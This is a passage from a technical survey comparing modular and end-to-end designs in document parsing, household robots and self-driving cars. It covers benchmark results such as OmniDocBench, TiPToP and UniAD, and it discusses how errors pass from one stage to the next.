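The two steps together need about 5 million comparisons, roughly 25 times fewer than reading the whole page at full resolution. The assumption that they cover half the page is realistic, because *Boosting Document Parsing Efficiency and Performance with Coarse-to-Fine Visual Processing* (2026) reports that the useful area averages less than 50%. Niu and colleagues report a smaller overall reduction, about tenfold, because not all of the work grows with the square of the image size.

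They also argue that short crops make a model less likely to invent text. According to the supplement to *OmniDocBench*, general vision-language models tended to omit text on dense pages and invent it on pages that were hard to read.

Labels for single regions are plentiful, too. *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a two-step system whose developers ran eight existing models on each cropped region and automatically accepted a label when the three most consistent models largely agreed. Early in training, with crops alone and only 9% of the eventual parsing data, the system scored 93.6 out of 100 on the main benchmark. End-to-end developers can now also produce full-page labels easily. *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) describes generating pages from HTML templates, so that the same source supplied both the image and the correct text.

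### Scores on OmniDocBench

The standard test of these systems is OmniDocBench, currently in version 1.6, which Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *MinerU2.5-Pro*, introduced in April 2026. It has 1,651 pages, including 296 new ones that they chose for difficulty. If $E$ is the share of text characters that a system gets wrong, and $F$ and $T$ are its scores for formulas and tables out of 100, the overall score is

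$$\text{overall} = \frac{100(1 - E) + F + T}{3}.$$

Reading order is scored separately and does not count towards this figure, so a system that puts whole paragraphs in the wrong order should lose little or nothing. Scores from version 1.5 are not comparable, because that version could give almost no credit for a correct multi-line formula if a system split the lines differently from the reference.

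The Xiaomi team collected the results in the table in September 2026. The last column shows results on Real5-OmniDocBench, which contains scans and photographs of version 1.5 pages, many of them warped, skewed or badly lit. *PaddleOCR-VL-1.6* (2026) and *TeleOCR* (Cai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describe two of the newer two-step systems.

| System | Design | Parameters | OmniDocBench v1.6 | Real5 |
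|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | Classical pipeline | not given | 78.44 | 60.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | not given | 86.59 | 78.66 |
| Qwen3-VL | General model | 235 billion | 89.78 | 88.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | General model | not given | 92.91 | 89.24 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | End-to-end reader | 3 billion | 90.25 | 73.01 |
| OvisOCR2 | End-to-end reader | 0.8 billion | 96.58 | 92.29 |
| PaddleOCR-VL | Two-step reader | 0.9 billion | 94.18 | 85.54 |
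| MinerU2.5-Pro | Two-step reader | 1.2 billion | 95.75 | 88.94 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | Two-step reader | 0.9 billion | 96.33 | 93.19 |
| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | Two-step reader | 0.8 billion | 96.83 | 95.24 |
| TeleOCR | Two-step reader | 1.2 billion | 96.87 | not given |

Marker is far behind, but stages alone cannot be the reason, because the leading systems have them too. The best end-to-end reader is within 0.3 points of the best two-step reader on version 1.6. It may already have caught up, since *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) appeared in October. OvisOCR2 also had the lowest reading-order error of any system in the comparison, which is where seeing the whole page at once ought to help. (Cai and colleagues credit TeleOCR with the best text recognition and reading order, but their own results put OvisOCR2 ahead on both.)

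### Design, size or training data

Xiaomi-OCR-0 and OvisOCR2 are the closest to a matched comparison, because both were built from the same small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. Xiaomi-OCR-0, the two-step system, leads by 0.25 points on version 1.6, but it was trained on different data and has an additional layout detector. A final round of reinforcement learning alone raised its score by 0.35 points, so the lead could easily have nothing to do with the two-step design. On Wild-OmniDocBench, another set of photographed pages, the two are practically tied at 87.94 and 87.91. Xiaomi-OCR-0 also learned to read whole pages in one pass, so running it both ways on the same pages would give a much cleaner comparison, like the one with SeamlessM4T in speech translation.

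Training data matter a great deal. Qwen3.5-0.8B scored 72.21 before Xiaomi's training and 96.83 after it. Wang and colleagues left the design of MinerU2.5 unchanged but expanded its training data from under 10 million to 65.5 million pages and changed the training procedure. These changes raised its score from 92.98 to 95.69. They also found that models of quite different designs failed on the same difficult pages.

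Size matters much less for this task. A version of Xiaomi's model that was specialized in reading pages and had five times as many parameters scored only 0.15 points higher. The general models in the table score lower than the specialized readers even though most are far larger, but they are not trained mainly to reproduce pages in this format.

Wang and colleagues ran an oracle test that shows where one of the models loses accuracy. They cropped the pages using the correct region boxes and had each model read the crops. The table gives the text error for whole pages and for these crops.

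| Model | Design | Whole pages | Correct crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Two-step | 0.036 | 0.019 |
| Qwen3-VL, 235 billion parameters | General | 0.063 | 0.021 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | End-to-end | 0.050 | 0.066 |
| FireRed-OCR | End-to-end | 0.037 | 0.140 |

When the regions are already located, Qwen3-VL reads text almost as accurately as MinerU2.5-Pro, so most of its deficit on whole pages seems to come from finding and separating the regions. Layout errors account for somewhat less than the full gain from using crops, because crops also make it easier to match the output to the right part of the reference.

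The two end-to-end readers did worse on crops than on whole pages. This looks like a training mismatch, since their input is normally a whole page. They also had to identify the type of region in each crop, whereas the two-step models take the region type as an input. A test designed around one system's interface can underrate other systems.

### When the page is not flat

*FinixDoc* (2026) points out that OmniDocBench's pages are relatively clean. Photographs are harder for a separate layout step because a layout detector usually marks regions with upright rectangles, which do not fit lines of text on a tilted or curved page. The crops then cut off words or include parts of neighbouring regions. Marker scored 70.27 on the scanned pages in Real5 but 41.27 on the skewed ones.

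Cai and colleagues tested this explanation by digitally flattening photographed pages before giving them to two-step systems, and reported a substantial improvement. They then trained TeleOCR to outline each region with a series of points, so that the outline can follow bends in the paper.

End-to-end models can also have this problem. DeepSeek-OCR 2 has no separate layout detector, but its score fell from 89.59 on scanned pages to 61.28 on skewed ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same on both.

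Models rank differently on photographs than on clean pages in PureDocBench, a benchmark from *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026). Cai and colleagues report that TeleOCR scored 86.90 on the clean pages and 70.85 on real photographs or recaptures of them, while OvisOCR2 fell from 82.14 to 66.61. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.04 on the clean pages but 71.98 on the photographed ones, slightly ahead of TeleOCR. Gemini's broader training on photographs of all kinds may explain this.

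### Charts, handwriting and position

An ordinary OCR stage can read the labels on a bar chart but not the heights of the bars. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well systems could recover the underlying data from 1,025 charts, and scores ranged from 1.2 to 92.6 out of 100. The lowest scores are partly due to default settings, which made several systems describe the charts instead of extracting the numbers.

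The benchmark covers 4,317 pages and also tests text, formatting, tables, forms and whether a system can locate content on the page. The best commercial document parser, LlamaParse, scored 90.1 overall, and the best general model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 85.7. LlamaIndex makes LlamaParse and also created the benchmark. Charts account for about 70% of the gap between the two systems. Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on plain text, 92.7 to 90.3, and nearly the same on tables. The result does not show that separate stages are better, because a document parser may itself use a general vision model.

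For handwriting, training data seem to matter more than whether a system is end-to-end or two-step. On a test of historical Chinese scripts in the Xiaomi report, the end-to-end systems HunyuanOCR-1.5 and DeepSeek-OCR scored 0.79 and 0.24, respectively. Among two-step systems, Xiaomi-OCR-0 scored 0.73 after training on synthetic calligraphy, and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scored 0.41.

The position of text on a page can carry meaning that a plain sequence of words loses. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* shows a CV on which a model gave one skill the score printed beside a neighbouring skill, and a laboratory document whose sidebar list of equipment was missing from the output. In another example, payment percentages were matched to the wrong items when the image was degraded but not when it was clean.

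*Qianfan-OCR* (2026) argues that pipelines permanently lose visual context once they have extracted the text. It describes a single model that can write out the layout before the text, which gives users an intermediate output to inspect while the model still has the image. *Structured Layout Priors for Robust Out-of-Distribution Visual Document Understanding* (2026) keeps a separate layout detector but passes the detections to the second stage together with the full page. The second stage still worked when the researchers removed many of the detections, so it did not depend entirely on the first stage being right.

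### Which errors reach the answer

Companies often use document readers to prepare files for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model. A name misspelled during recognition may prevent the search from finding the passage, and a misread number in a passage it does find can end up in the answer.

*OCR Hinders RAG* (2024) introduced OHRBench, a benchmark of documents from seven domains, to measure these effects. It separates errors of meaning, such as a changed word or number, from formatting errors, such as different markup around the same words. Errors of meaning consistently hurt both retrieval and answers, while formatting errors affected only some search methods and language models.

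Which errors matter depends on the document. Missing bold type is usually harmless, but missing strikethrough can put deleted terms back into a contract. Structural errors can also be serious. *How Do Document Parsers Break?* (2026) altered pages so that parsers lost some of the page structure, then had language models answer questions from the parsers' output. Accuracy fell with both parsers and all three language models tested.

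Standard accuracy scores are a poor guide to this kind of damage. On a page of 3,000 characters, reading 1,250 as 1,350 lowers the text score by about 0.03 points out of 100. Doulcet and colleagues therefore designed their scoring so that a critical error lowers the score by at least ten points, however long the page. When Mistral's OCR system invented a table of percentages, its output scored 98.6 on an older measure, the same as a correct version, but 58.7 on the new one. Doulcet and colleagues set the penalties using their own judgement and have yet to test how well the scores predict errors in later applications.

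A better parser does not always produce better answers. *Empirical Evaluation of PDF Parsing and Chunking for Financial Question Answering* (2026) found that the choice of parser strongly affected answers about financial documents, but that simple combinations of parsers and search methods often did as well as more complex ones. Larger language models answered substantially more questions correctly, but the gains levelled off beyond medium-sized models.

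## Robots in homes: modules compared with single trained policies

A robot that turns into the wrong room or knocks over a cup has to make its next decision in the situation it just changed, whereas misreading a word leaves the rest of the page the same. The robot may also be able to notice its mistake and try again. Comparisons of robot designs therefore depend on both how many errors occur and what happens after them.

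A policy is the rule that chooses a robot's next action from its sensor readings. An end-to-end policy is a single network that turns camera images into movements. A modular robot uses a cascade of separate components to recognize objects, plan and move.

### Finding objects in unfamiliar homes

In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) tested three systems on the same wheeled robot in six homes that were new to all three. In each trial the robot had to find an object of a given kind, such as a bed or a potted plant, and stop within a metre of it. It was allowed at most 200 steps and 20 collisions. Each system had 60 trials.

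Two of the systems share most of their parts. Both recognize objects in the camera image, mark them on a map and plan a route across it. They differ in where they send the robot while the target is still out of sight. The classical system heads for the nearest unexplored area, while the modular system uses a network that has learned from simulated homes where such objects tend to be. The end-to-end policy has no map and directly outputs the next step: forward 25 cm, turn 30 degrees, or stop. (It is not purely end-to-end, because a separately trained network labels the objects in each image for it.)

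The modular system succeeded in 90% of the real-world trials, the classical one in 80% and the end-to-end policy in 23%. The headline scores in simulation are 81%, 78% and 77%, but the 77% belongs to a different version of the end-to-end policy from the one that scored 23%. The 54-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much a single policy lost on leaving the simulator. Gervet and colleagues trained four versions and gave each ten trials in one real home before choosing one for the full study. The table shows success rates in percent. Each version keeps the changes made in the row above it.

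| System | Simulation | One real home |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, simulator's camera settings | 77 | 0 |
| End-to-end, robot's camera settings | 71 | 0 |
| End-to-end, object labels from a network trained on real photographs | 61 | 10 |
| End-to-end, no reinforcement learning in the simulator | 48 | 30 |
| Classical | 78 | 90 |
| Modular | 81 | 90 |

The researchers deployed the fourth version, so the actual drop from simulation to the real world was from 48% to 23%, or 25 points. Each change to the policy lowered its score in simulation, but the last two raised it in the real home. The version with the highest simulation score, 77%, failed all ten of its real trials, so anyone choosing by simulation score would have picked a policy that did not work. With only ten trials per version, though, the rise from no successes to three could be partly luck.

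The simulation scores have other problems. The simulator allowed 500 steps, compared with 200 in the real trials, although only eight of the end-to-end policy's 46 real failures came from running out of steps without also exceeding the collision limit. Of the modular system's 1,093 simulated trials, the simulator scored 157 as failures because the robot stopped at a suitable object that nobody had labelled. Counting these as successes raised the system's score from 67% to 81%. Gervet and colleagues describe this correction only for the modular system.

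The modular system's lead over the classical one is also uncertain. In ten of the real trials, only one of the two succeeded. The modular system did so in eight of those, which could be due to chance. The gap between the modular system's 54 successes and the end-to-end policy's 14 is far too large to be due to chance.

### Why the map carries over from simulation

A mobile robot needs constant supervision while it learns, so both learned systems were trained to navigate in a simulator built from 3D scans of homes. The scans have realistic layouts, but images rendered from them do not look quite like photographs.

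The modular system first uses a network trained on ordinary photographs to label the pixels that belong to each object. The software uses distances from a depth camera to place the labelled pixels in three dimensions, then flattens them onto a floor plan with cells 5 cm wide. The plan has one layer for each kind of object, and further layers for obstacles, explored areas and the robot's present and past positions. Each cell in a layer holds a 1 or a 0. The exploration network receives only this plan and the name of the target. Every 25 steps it picks a point to head for, and a conventional planner works out the route.

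A bed becomes a patch of 1s in both real and simulated bedrooms, so the exploration network has little training mismatch even though it learned entirely in simulation. The end-to-end policy receives the images themselves, so differences between real and simulated images affect it at every step. Gervet and colleagues measured the effect of those differences on object recognition, using a standard score from 0 to 1. A network trained on real photographs fell from 0.50 on real images to 0.35 on simulated ones, and one trained on simulated images fell from 0.45 on simulated images to 0.10 on real ones.

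This works because the interface discards information. The map leaves out colour, texture and lighting, which the simulator reproduces badly and the exploration network can work without. The compressing stage that Turgeman and Tirer analysed helped in a similar way, by removing coordinates that a classifier did not need.

The study does not show that the benefit requires separate stages. Gervet and colleagues did not test an end-to-end policy that received only the labelled images, without the originals, and such a policy might also have transferred well. They also used a single policy to represent the end-to-end approach, and one of them had developed the modular method. *Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents* (Chaplot, 2021) presents the modular method alongside earlier work that used end-to-end learning for short-term navigation, such as avoiding obstacles, and reserves the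 modular method for longer searches.

Simulation was also a poor guide to which stage needed work. In an oracle test in the simulator, Gervet and colleagues gave the modular system correct object labels, and its automatically scored successes rose from 733 to 843 out of 1,093. This suggested that improving recognition was a priority, but recognition caused none of the system's six failures in real homes. Five came from depth sensor errors. Noise, which can close off a doorway on the map, caused three of these, and reflections in television screens caused the other two. The simulator provides perfect depth readings, so no test in it could have revealed these problems.

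### A chain with no second chance

A robot has many chances to correct its course while navigating, but fewer to correct mistakes when picking up an object and carrying it elsewhere, especially if it cannot tell that it has failed.

*OK-Robot* (Liu, Orru and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that fetches household objects using models that other groups had already trained. Someone first films the room with a phone. Software detects the objects in the video and, for each location, stores a vector describing what is there. Given a request such as "blue body wash", the robot finds the location whose vector best matches the words and drives to it. Another model suggests grasps, and the robot tries the most promising one, then carries the object to its destination. The robot follows these steps in a fixed order, with no error detection.

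In ten homes left as they were, the robot completed 58.5% of 171 attempts. Liu and colleagues then tidied each home twice, clearing clutter, moving objects to more accessible places and excluding those with ambiguous descriptions. The table gives percentages of all attempts, except in the last column, which covers only attempts where the robot had found the object.

| State of the homes | Object not found | Pickup failed | Drop failed | Success | Pickup failed, if found |
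|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they were | 15 | 25 | 1.5 | 58.5 | 29 |
| Tidied once | 12 | 16 | about 2 | about 70 | 18 |
| Tidied twice | 4 | 13 | 0.6 | 82.4 | 14 |

The last column is needed to apply the multiplication rule correctly. In the untidied homes the robot found the object in 85% of attempts, so the 25% of attempts that ended in a failed pickup are 29% of the pickups it tried. The drop then failed in 1.5 of the remaining 60 attempts per hundred, or 2.5%. The product is

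$$0.85 \times 0.706 \times 0.975 \approx 0.585.$$

If 25% and 1.5% were the stages' own failure rates, the result would be about 63%, which is too high. After the second tidying, the same calculation gives $0.96 \times 0.865 \times 0.993 \approx 0.824$.

Tidying removed most of the search failures but only about half of the failed pickups. The difficult objects also dropped out, so the table overstates how much tidying would help with a fixed set of objects.

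Retrying failed pickups would have raised the success rate about as much as the first tidying did. If the robot could detect failed pickups in the untidied homes and correct half of them, another 12.5 objects per hundred would reach the final stage, and the success rate would rise to about 71%. Liu and colleagues propose error detection and retries.

Some failures came from poor fits between components. A search for "grey eye glass box" failed, while "grey eyeglass box" found the object. The grasping model was not designed for this robot's gripper, so some of the grasps it suggested were impossible to carry out. Hardware problems, such as cameras drifting out of calibration, caused 7.5% of attempts to fail across all levels of tidiness, and a single trained policy would have had to handle them too.

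### Planning a whole task from one look

TiPToP, a more recent modular system, can plan several steps at once. Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared it with π0.5-DROID, a vision-language-action model, which is a network trained to turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot actions. π0.5-DROID is a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 with further training on 350 hours of demonstrations from the type of robot arm used in the test. TiPToP had no robot training data.

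TiPToP starts from a single pair of images. One model estimates depth, another suggests grasps, and Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 lists the objects and turns the instruction into a formal goal. For "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray", the goal is that one packet is on the left tray and another on the right. A planner then searches for a sequence of movements that reaches the goal without collisions. In this example, a can of Sprite blocked every grasp on one packet, so the planner added a step to move the can. The arm carries out the plan without using new images, while π0.5-DROID keeps choosing new movements as images come in.

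| Type of task | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|
| One object, no distractions | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Distracting objects nearby | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Instruction needs interpretation | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| All tasks | 98 of 165 | 55 of 165 |

TiPToP's designers ran 40 of these trials, in which TiPToP succeeded 28 times and π0.5-DROID 9 times. A team at the University of Pennsylvania ran 75, in which TiPToP succeeded 42 times and π0.5-DROID 27 times. Another of the paper's authors, at MIT, ran the other 50 in simulation, where TiPToP succeeded 28 times and π0.5-DROID 19 times. The Pennsylvania team's members are also co-authors, but they had no part in developing TiPToP. TiPToP led by 20 percentage points in their trials, compared with nearly 48 in the designers' trials. The tasks were different, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the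 designers were biased, but the smaller lead is the safer estimate.

TiPToP's loss on the simplest tasks comes from one scene. It failed all ten attempts to put a simulated banana in a bin, while π0.5-DROID succeeded in nine of ten. Across the other simplest tasks, TiPToP succeeded 22 times out of 30 and π0.5-DROID 18 times. By default, TiPToP's perception stage represents each object by its convex hull, roughly the shape it would have if tightly wrapped. This fills in the inside of the banana's curve, so the planner works from the wrong shape. TiPToP can use a more detailed reconstruction, but this takes about 10 seconds per object.

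TiPToP also does badly when a grasp slips. It moved all the red cubes to a plate in only one of five trials, while π0.5-DROID, which can try again, succeeded in all five. But TiPToP saves time by looking at the scene only once. On a simple cracker task, its successful trials averaged 14.9 seconds, compared with 32.2 for π0.5-DROID, partly because π0.5-DROID often hovered over objects and repeated its grasps.

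The comparison is not matched, because TiPToP can use a general vision-language model to work out which toy is "the largest" or which plate matches a toy's colour. Some of its lead on such instructions may come from that model, and a single policy built on an equally capable model might do better. Results on multi-step tasks are better evidence for the planner, because many of those instructions were simple. For example, TiPToP succeeded nine times out of ten on "put 3 cubes into the bowl", while π0.5-DROID never did.

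### Tracing a failure to its stage

Shen and colleagues ran TiPToP on another 173 trials of their own and used its logs to find the cause of each failure. There were 55:

- 31 in grasping, where the gripper missed the object or lost hold of it;
- 13 in reconstructing the shapes of objects;
- 6 in recognizing objects or interpreting the instruction;
- 5 in planning, where the planner ran out of time.

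If better grasping had turned all 31 failures in the first group into successes, the success rate would have risen from 68% to 86%. That is an upper limit, because some of those trials might still have failed at a later stage. An oracle test would settle this, but a correct grasp is harder to supply than a correct transcript. The label "grasping" also covers two weaknesses. The grasping model produces some bad grasps, and the execution stage cannot detect or retry a failed grasp. Engineers could reduce the 31 failures by working on either.

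A failure may become visible at a later stage than the one that caused it. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that combined ready-made robot skills, run the programs in simulation and revise them. In one task, the robot had to hang up a wrench but kept missing. When the language model was told only how each attempt ended, it kept rewriting the final reaching movement, although the error was in the earlier estimate of the position of the wrench's ring. When it received a report on the outcome of every skill, its programs succeeded in 90% of new trials, compared with 7% before.

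Across five tasks, the success rate was 52% with reports on each skill, 36% with reports on each movement, and 25% with reports on only the final outcome. More detail did not always help. Reports on movements contained no information about perception. On one task, packing syringes, the success rate was 90% with reports on only the final outcome and 50% with reports on each skill. Still, this kind of repair is possible only if the system has intermediate results to report.

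### Training vision and control together

The best early evidence for end-to-end training in robotics comes from tasks that depend on precise movement. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (2015), Levine and colleagues trained a robot to hang a coat hanger on a rack, push a block into a shape-sorting cube, fit the claw of a toy hammer under a nail, and screw a cap onto a bottle.

They compared three ways of connecting vision to control. In the first, a vision network estimates the target's coordinates and passes them on. In the second, the vision network has the same training but passes on its internal features, which contain more information than the coordinates. In the third, training on the task adjusts both the vision layers and the control layers. The table gives success rates, in percent, for target positions used in training.

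| Task | Coordinates passed on | Features passed on | Trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat hanger | 55.6 | 88.9 | 100 |
| Shape-sorting cube | 0 | 70.4 | 96.3 |
| Toy hammer | 8.9 | 62.2 | 91.1 |
| Bottle cap | not given | 55.6 | 88.9 |

Passing on features instead of coordinates made a large difference, and training everything together added another 11 to 33 points. A likely reason is that training a vision network to estimate positions penalizes all errors of the same size equally, even though some matter far more to the task. The block has to go all the way into its hole, and a small error in the wrong direction is enough to prevent that.

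These results are consistent with those from the six homes. Levine and colleagues trained and tested the robot on the same objects in the same surroundings, so it did not have to adapt from simulated to real images. The jointly trained network's vision layers had also first learned to estimate positions, and this intermediate target helped the network. Gülçehre and Bengio's network likewise needed its shape labels only at the start.

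### Data from the right setting

The same pattern appears on MolmoSpaces, a simulated benchmark of household tasks from the Allen Institute for AI. Shen and colleagues report results for nine of its tasks, with 1,000 trials each. All nine involve picking up an object, and some also involve placing it. A trial succeeds if the robot reaches the goal at any point.

TiPToP averaged 46.1%. WALL-OSS-0.5, the best of its rivals not trained on data from this simulator, averaged 41.3%. MolmoBot, a vision-language-action model that was trained on data from the simulator, reached 60.1%. (The eight task scores listed for MolmoBot average 68%, so they probably come from the best version for each task.) On the basic pickup task, MolmoBot scored 92.8% and TiPToP 68.7%. TiPToP beat MolmoBot only at placing one object next to another, by 38.0% to 28.7%.

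TiPToP received exact depth readings from the simulator, an advantage it lacks on a real robot, so one of its stages was in effect already undergoing an oracle test. But it used only a wrist camera, while other systems had several views.

TiPToP's earlier lead of 98 to 55 was over π0.5-DROID alone, and newer policies would probably narrow it. On this benchmark, π0.5-DROID scored 13.6%, the lowest of the five single policies without matching data. WALL-OSS-0.5 scored three times as much and beat TiPToP on the basic tasks of picking up an object and placing one.

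Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, has reported a large gain from training on its dataset of human behaviour. Its Helix 2.5 model completed 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without the dataset, according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026). The tasks included folding towels and making beds, and only fully completed tasks counted. These are the company's own figures, and they are not comparable with OK-Robot's 58.5%, because making a bed is much harder than moving a bottle and OK-Robot has no skill for it.

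A single policy still has interfaces with the camera and the motors, and these can fail. Hochedel and Lalonde (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, adapted the open-source model OpenVLA to a UR5e, a common industrial arm. The model's predictions looked promising on recorded data, but the arm behaved unstably when the model controlled it. They attribute much of this to mismatches in coordinate systems, timing and image processing, along with gaps in the training data. If the model and the arm define directions differently, a sensible prediction can produce a bad movement, and the camera then shows a scene that the demonstrations never covered.

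The same type of arm has worked better with other systems. Shen and colleagues moved TiPToP to a UR5e in two to three hours by describing the new arm to the planner and connecting its camera and controls, though they give no success rate for it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company's π0.7 model folded clothes with two UR5e arms, although it had been trained to fold only on much smaller ones. Its training data included other tasks on the industrial arms, and so covered how they move. Such broad data weakens one of the main arguments for modules, that engineers can transfer them to a new robot without collecting demonstrations again.

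### Slow decisions and fast reactions

Large developers continue to invest in vision-language-action models. In July 2026, Google introduced one that controls a robot's whole body (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). In November it announced a successor, which Parada (2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*) calls the company's most capable vision-language-action model.

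Some robot systems have two levels, with a slower model that selects the next step and a faster policy that carries it out. In Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from 2025, the upper level passes on written instructions, which people can read. In Figure's first Helix model, from the same year, the upper level passes a vector, which people can't read, to a lower level trained together with it.

The upper level can also be a language model that writes a program in advance. In the study by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, programs from Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 41% of simulated trials at the first attempt and 81% after two rounds of feedback, compared with 82% for programs written by people. Other models gained far less from the same feedback, with Claude Sonnet 5 going from 45% to 46%. All the models could use skills that human experts had written for these tasks, so the results do not show that a language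 model could have built the robot's abilities from scratch.

Combining a planner with learned policies suits tasks whose steps depend on one another but are each hard to plan in advance. The planner in TiPToP can determine that a can has to be moved before the crackers, and a policy that keeps observing the scene can recover if the can slips. Shen and colleagues suggest combining the two by letting the planner call learned policies as individual skills. The planner would need a description of when each skill will work and what it will change, which engineers would have to specify or the system would have to learn.

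For a short task that needs constant adjustment, such as screwing on a cap, a single policy works better if there is enough training data from similar robots and surroundings. Without such data, modules work better because each can learn from photographs, simulated floor plans or other plentiful data. Modules also do better when an instruction needs interpretation or a task has many dependent steps, provided the robot checks its progress. TiPToP and OK-Robot do not check their progress, and failed pickups were the largest source of failure for both.

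## Self-driving cars: from separate modules to jointly trained ones

Designers of self-driving cars, like designers of household robots, choose between separate modules and a single trained policy, but a car moves faster and has fewer chances to retry. Driving researchers have also developed a compromise, in which they train the modules together on the final task of planning a path but keep the modules' outputs readable by people. Several such systems score well on a standard test, but a planner that receives no camera images can match some of those scores.

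### The classical stack

The traditional design, often called a stack, is a cascade of four stages. Perception turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects and a map of the lanes. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path for the car, and control turns that path into steering, braking and acceleration.

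The perception stage usually passes on each object as a box with a position, size, heading, speed and label, such as "car" or "pedestrian". This format is compact and easy to check, but it leaves out a lot of information. A cyclist glancing over one shoulder is more likely to turn than one looking straight ahead, yet both can have the same box. The perception stage must also select which uncertain detections to pass on. If it drops everything below 50% confidence, the planner receives no information about a shape with a 40% chance of being a child.

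Testing each stage alone can hide these losses. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* that prediction benchmarks usually supply perfect object positions, so a model that scores better may not make the car drive better.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how perception errors can disrupt the next stage, path prediction. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software labelled her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, the system ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path, so it did not recognise that she was walking steadily into the car's lane. It identified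 an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back braking for a second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms.

The wrong labels alone might not have been fatal, but the software also discarded the pedestrian's successive positions, which showed where she was heading regardless of how it labeled her. The system's designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The software was only part of the explanation. Investigators found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and they criticized Uber's safety procedures.

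### UniAD: readable tasks trained together

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, which keeps the familiar tasks but trains them together. It first combines images from the car's cameras into a grid of vectors that describes the surroundings from above. A tracking module follows other road users, and a mapping module identifies lanes and crossings. A forecasting module predicts several possible paths for each road user, and an occupancy module predicts which areas of the grid will be occupied. The planner then takes a command to turn left, turn right or keep going forward, and produces a path for the car.

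Each module can output something readable, such as a box or the outline of a lane, but it mainly passes on a set of vectors called queries. Each tracking query represents one road user. A query can carry details that a box leaves out, and training can adjust it to reduce errors in the plan. Hu and colleagues describe a case in which the planned path remained reasonable even though the tracking module missed objects or got headings badly wrong.

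Joint training also addresses the mismatch between a module's inputs in training and in use. The supplement to *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* notes that forecasting modules usually learn from annotated boxes, which a car on the road does not have. UniAD's forecasting module learns from the tracking module's output instead.

Systems of this kind minimize a weighted sum of errors on all their tasks. In *UniTeD* (2026), a more recent example, the sum is

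$$L_{\text{total}} = \lambda_{\text{det}} L_{\text{det}} + \lambda_{\text{mot}} L_{\text{mot}} + \lambda_{\text{map}} L_{\text{map}} + \lambda_{\text{plan}} L_{\text{plan}},$$

where the terms cover detection, motion prediction, mapping and planning. The weights $\lambda$ determine how much accuracy on the readable tasks the designers will give up for a better plan.

Hu and colleagues trained versions of UniAD without some of the extra tasks to find out what those tasks contribute. They tested each version on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives. The table gives the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds, and the percentage of plans that would have hit something.

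| Tasks trained alongside planning | Distance, metres | Collisions, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.131 | 0.773 |
| Tracking, mapping and forecasting | 1.014 | 0.717 |
| Tracking, mapping, forecasting and occupancy | 1.004 | 0.430 |
| The same four tasks, in separate branches | 1.154 | 0.941 |

Tracking, mapping and forecasting brought the plans about 12 cm closer to the human's path but reduced collisions only slightly. Adding occupancy cut collisions by 40% but barely changed the distance. The results do not separate the contributions of tracking and mapping to planning, though both improved forecasting. Tracking reduced the average forecasting error from 0.815 to 0.751 metres, and adding mapping reduced it to 0.736.

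Some of the benefit of occupancy prediction may not come from joint training. At inference, a final correction step moves UniAD's planned path away from areas that the occupancy module predicts will be occupied. In a separate experiment, this step alone reduced the average collision rate from about 0.73% to 0.53%. Hu and colleagues did not compare UniAD with a cascade of the same modules trained separately, which would be the matched comparison.

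### PARA-Drive: the same tasks side by side

The extra tasks could help because the planner uses their results, or because learning them improves the features that all the modules share. Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues (2024), in *PARA-Drive*, distinguished between these explanations by removing connections from UniAD. Under their stricter scoring, removing both the final correction step and the link from mapping to forecasting lowered the collision rate from 0.40% to 0.13%. The link carried noisy mapping vectors, and the correction step often produced zigzag paths.

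PARA-Drive runs all its modules in parallel from the shared grid of vectors, and the planner receives nothing from the other modules. It had a collision rate of 0.17%. Engineers can switch off the other modules while the car is driving, which makes the system nearly three times as fast as UniAD.

The extra tasks were still necessary during training. Weng and colleagues removed them one at a time from a parallel version of the system:

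| Task removed from training | Collisions, % | Plans leaving the road, % | Plans in a different lane from the human, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| Mapping | 0.16 | 0.71 | 3.03 |
| Occupancy | 0.64 | 4.19 | 4.43 |
| Forecasting | 0.60 | 4.05 | 4.49 |

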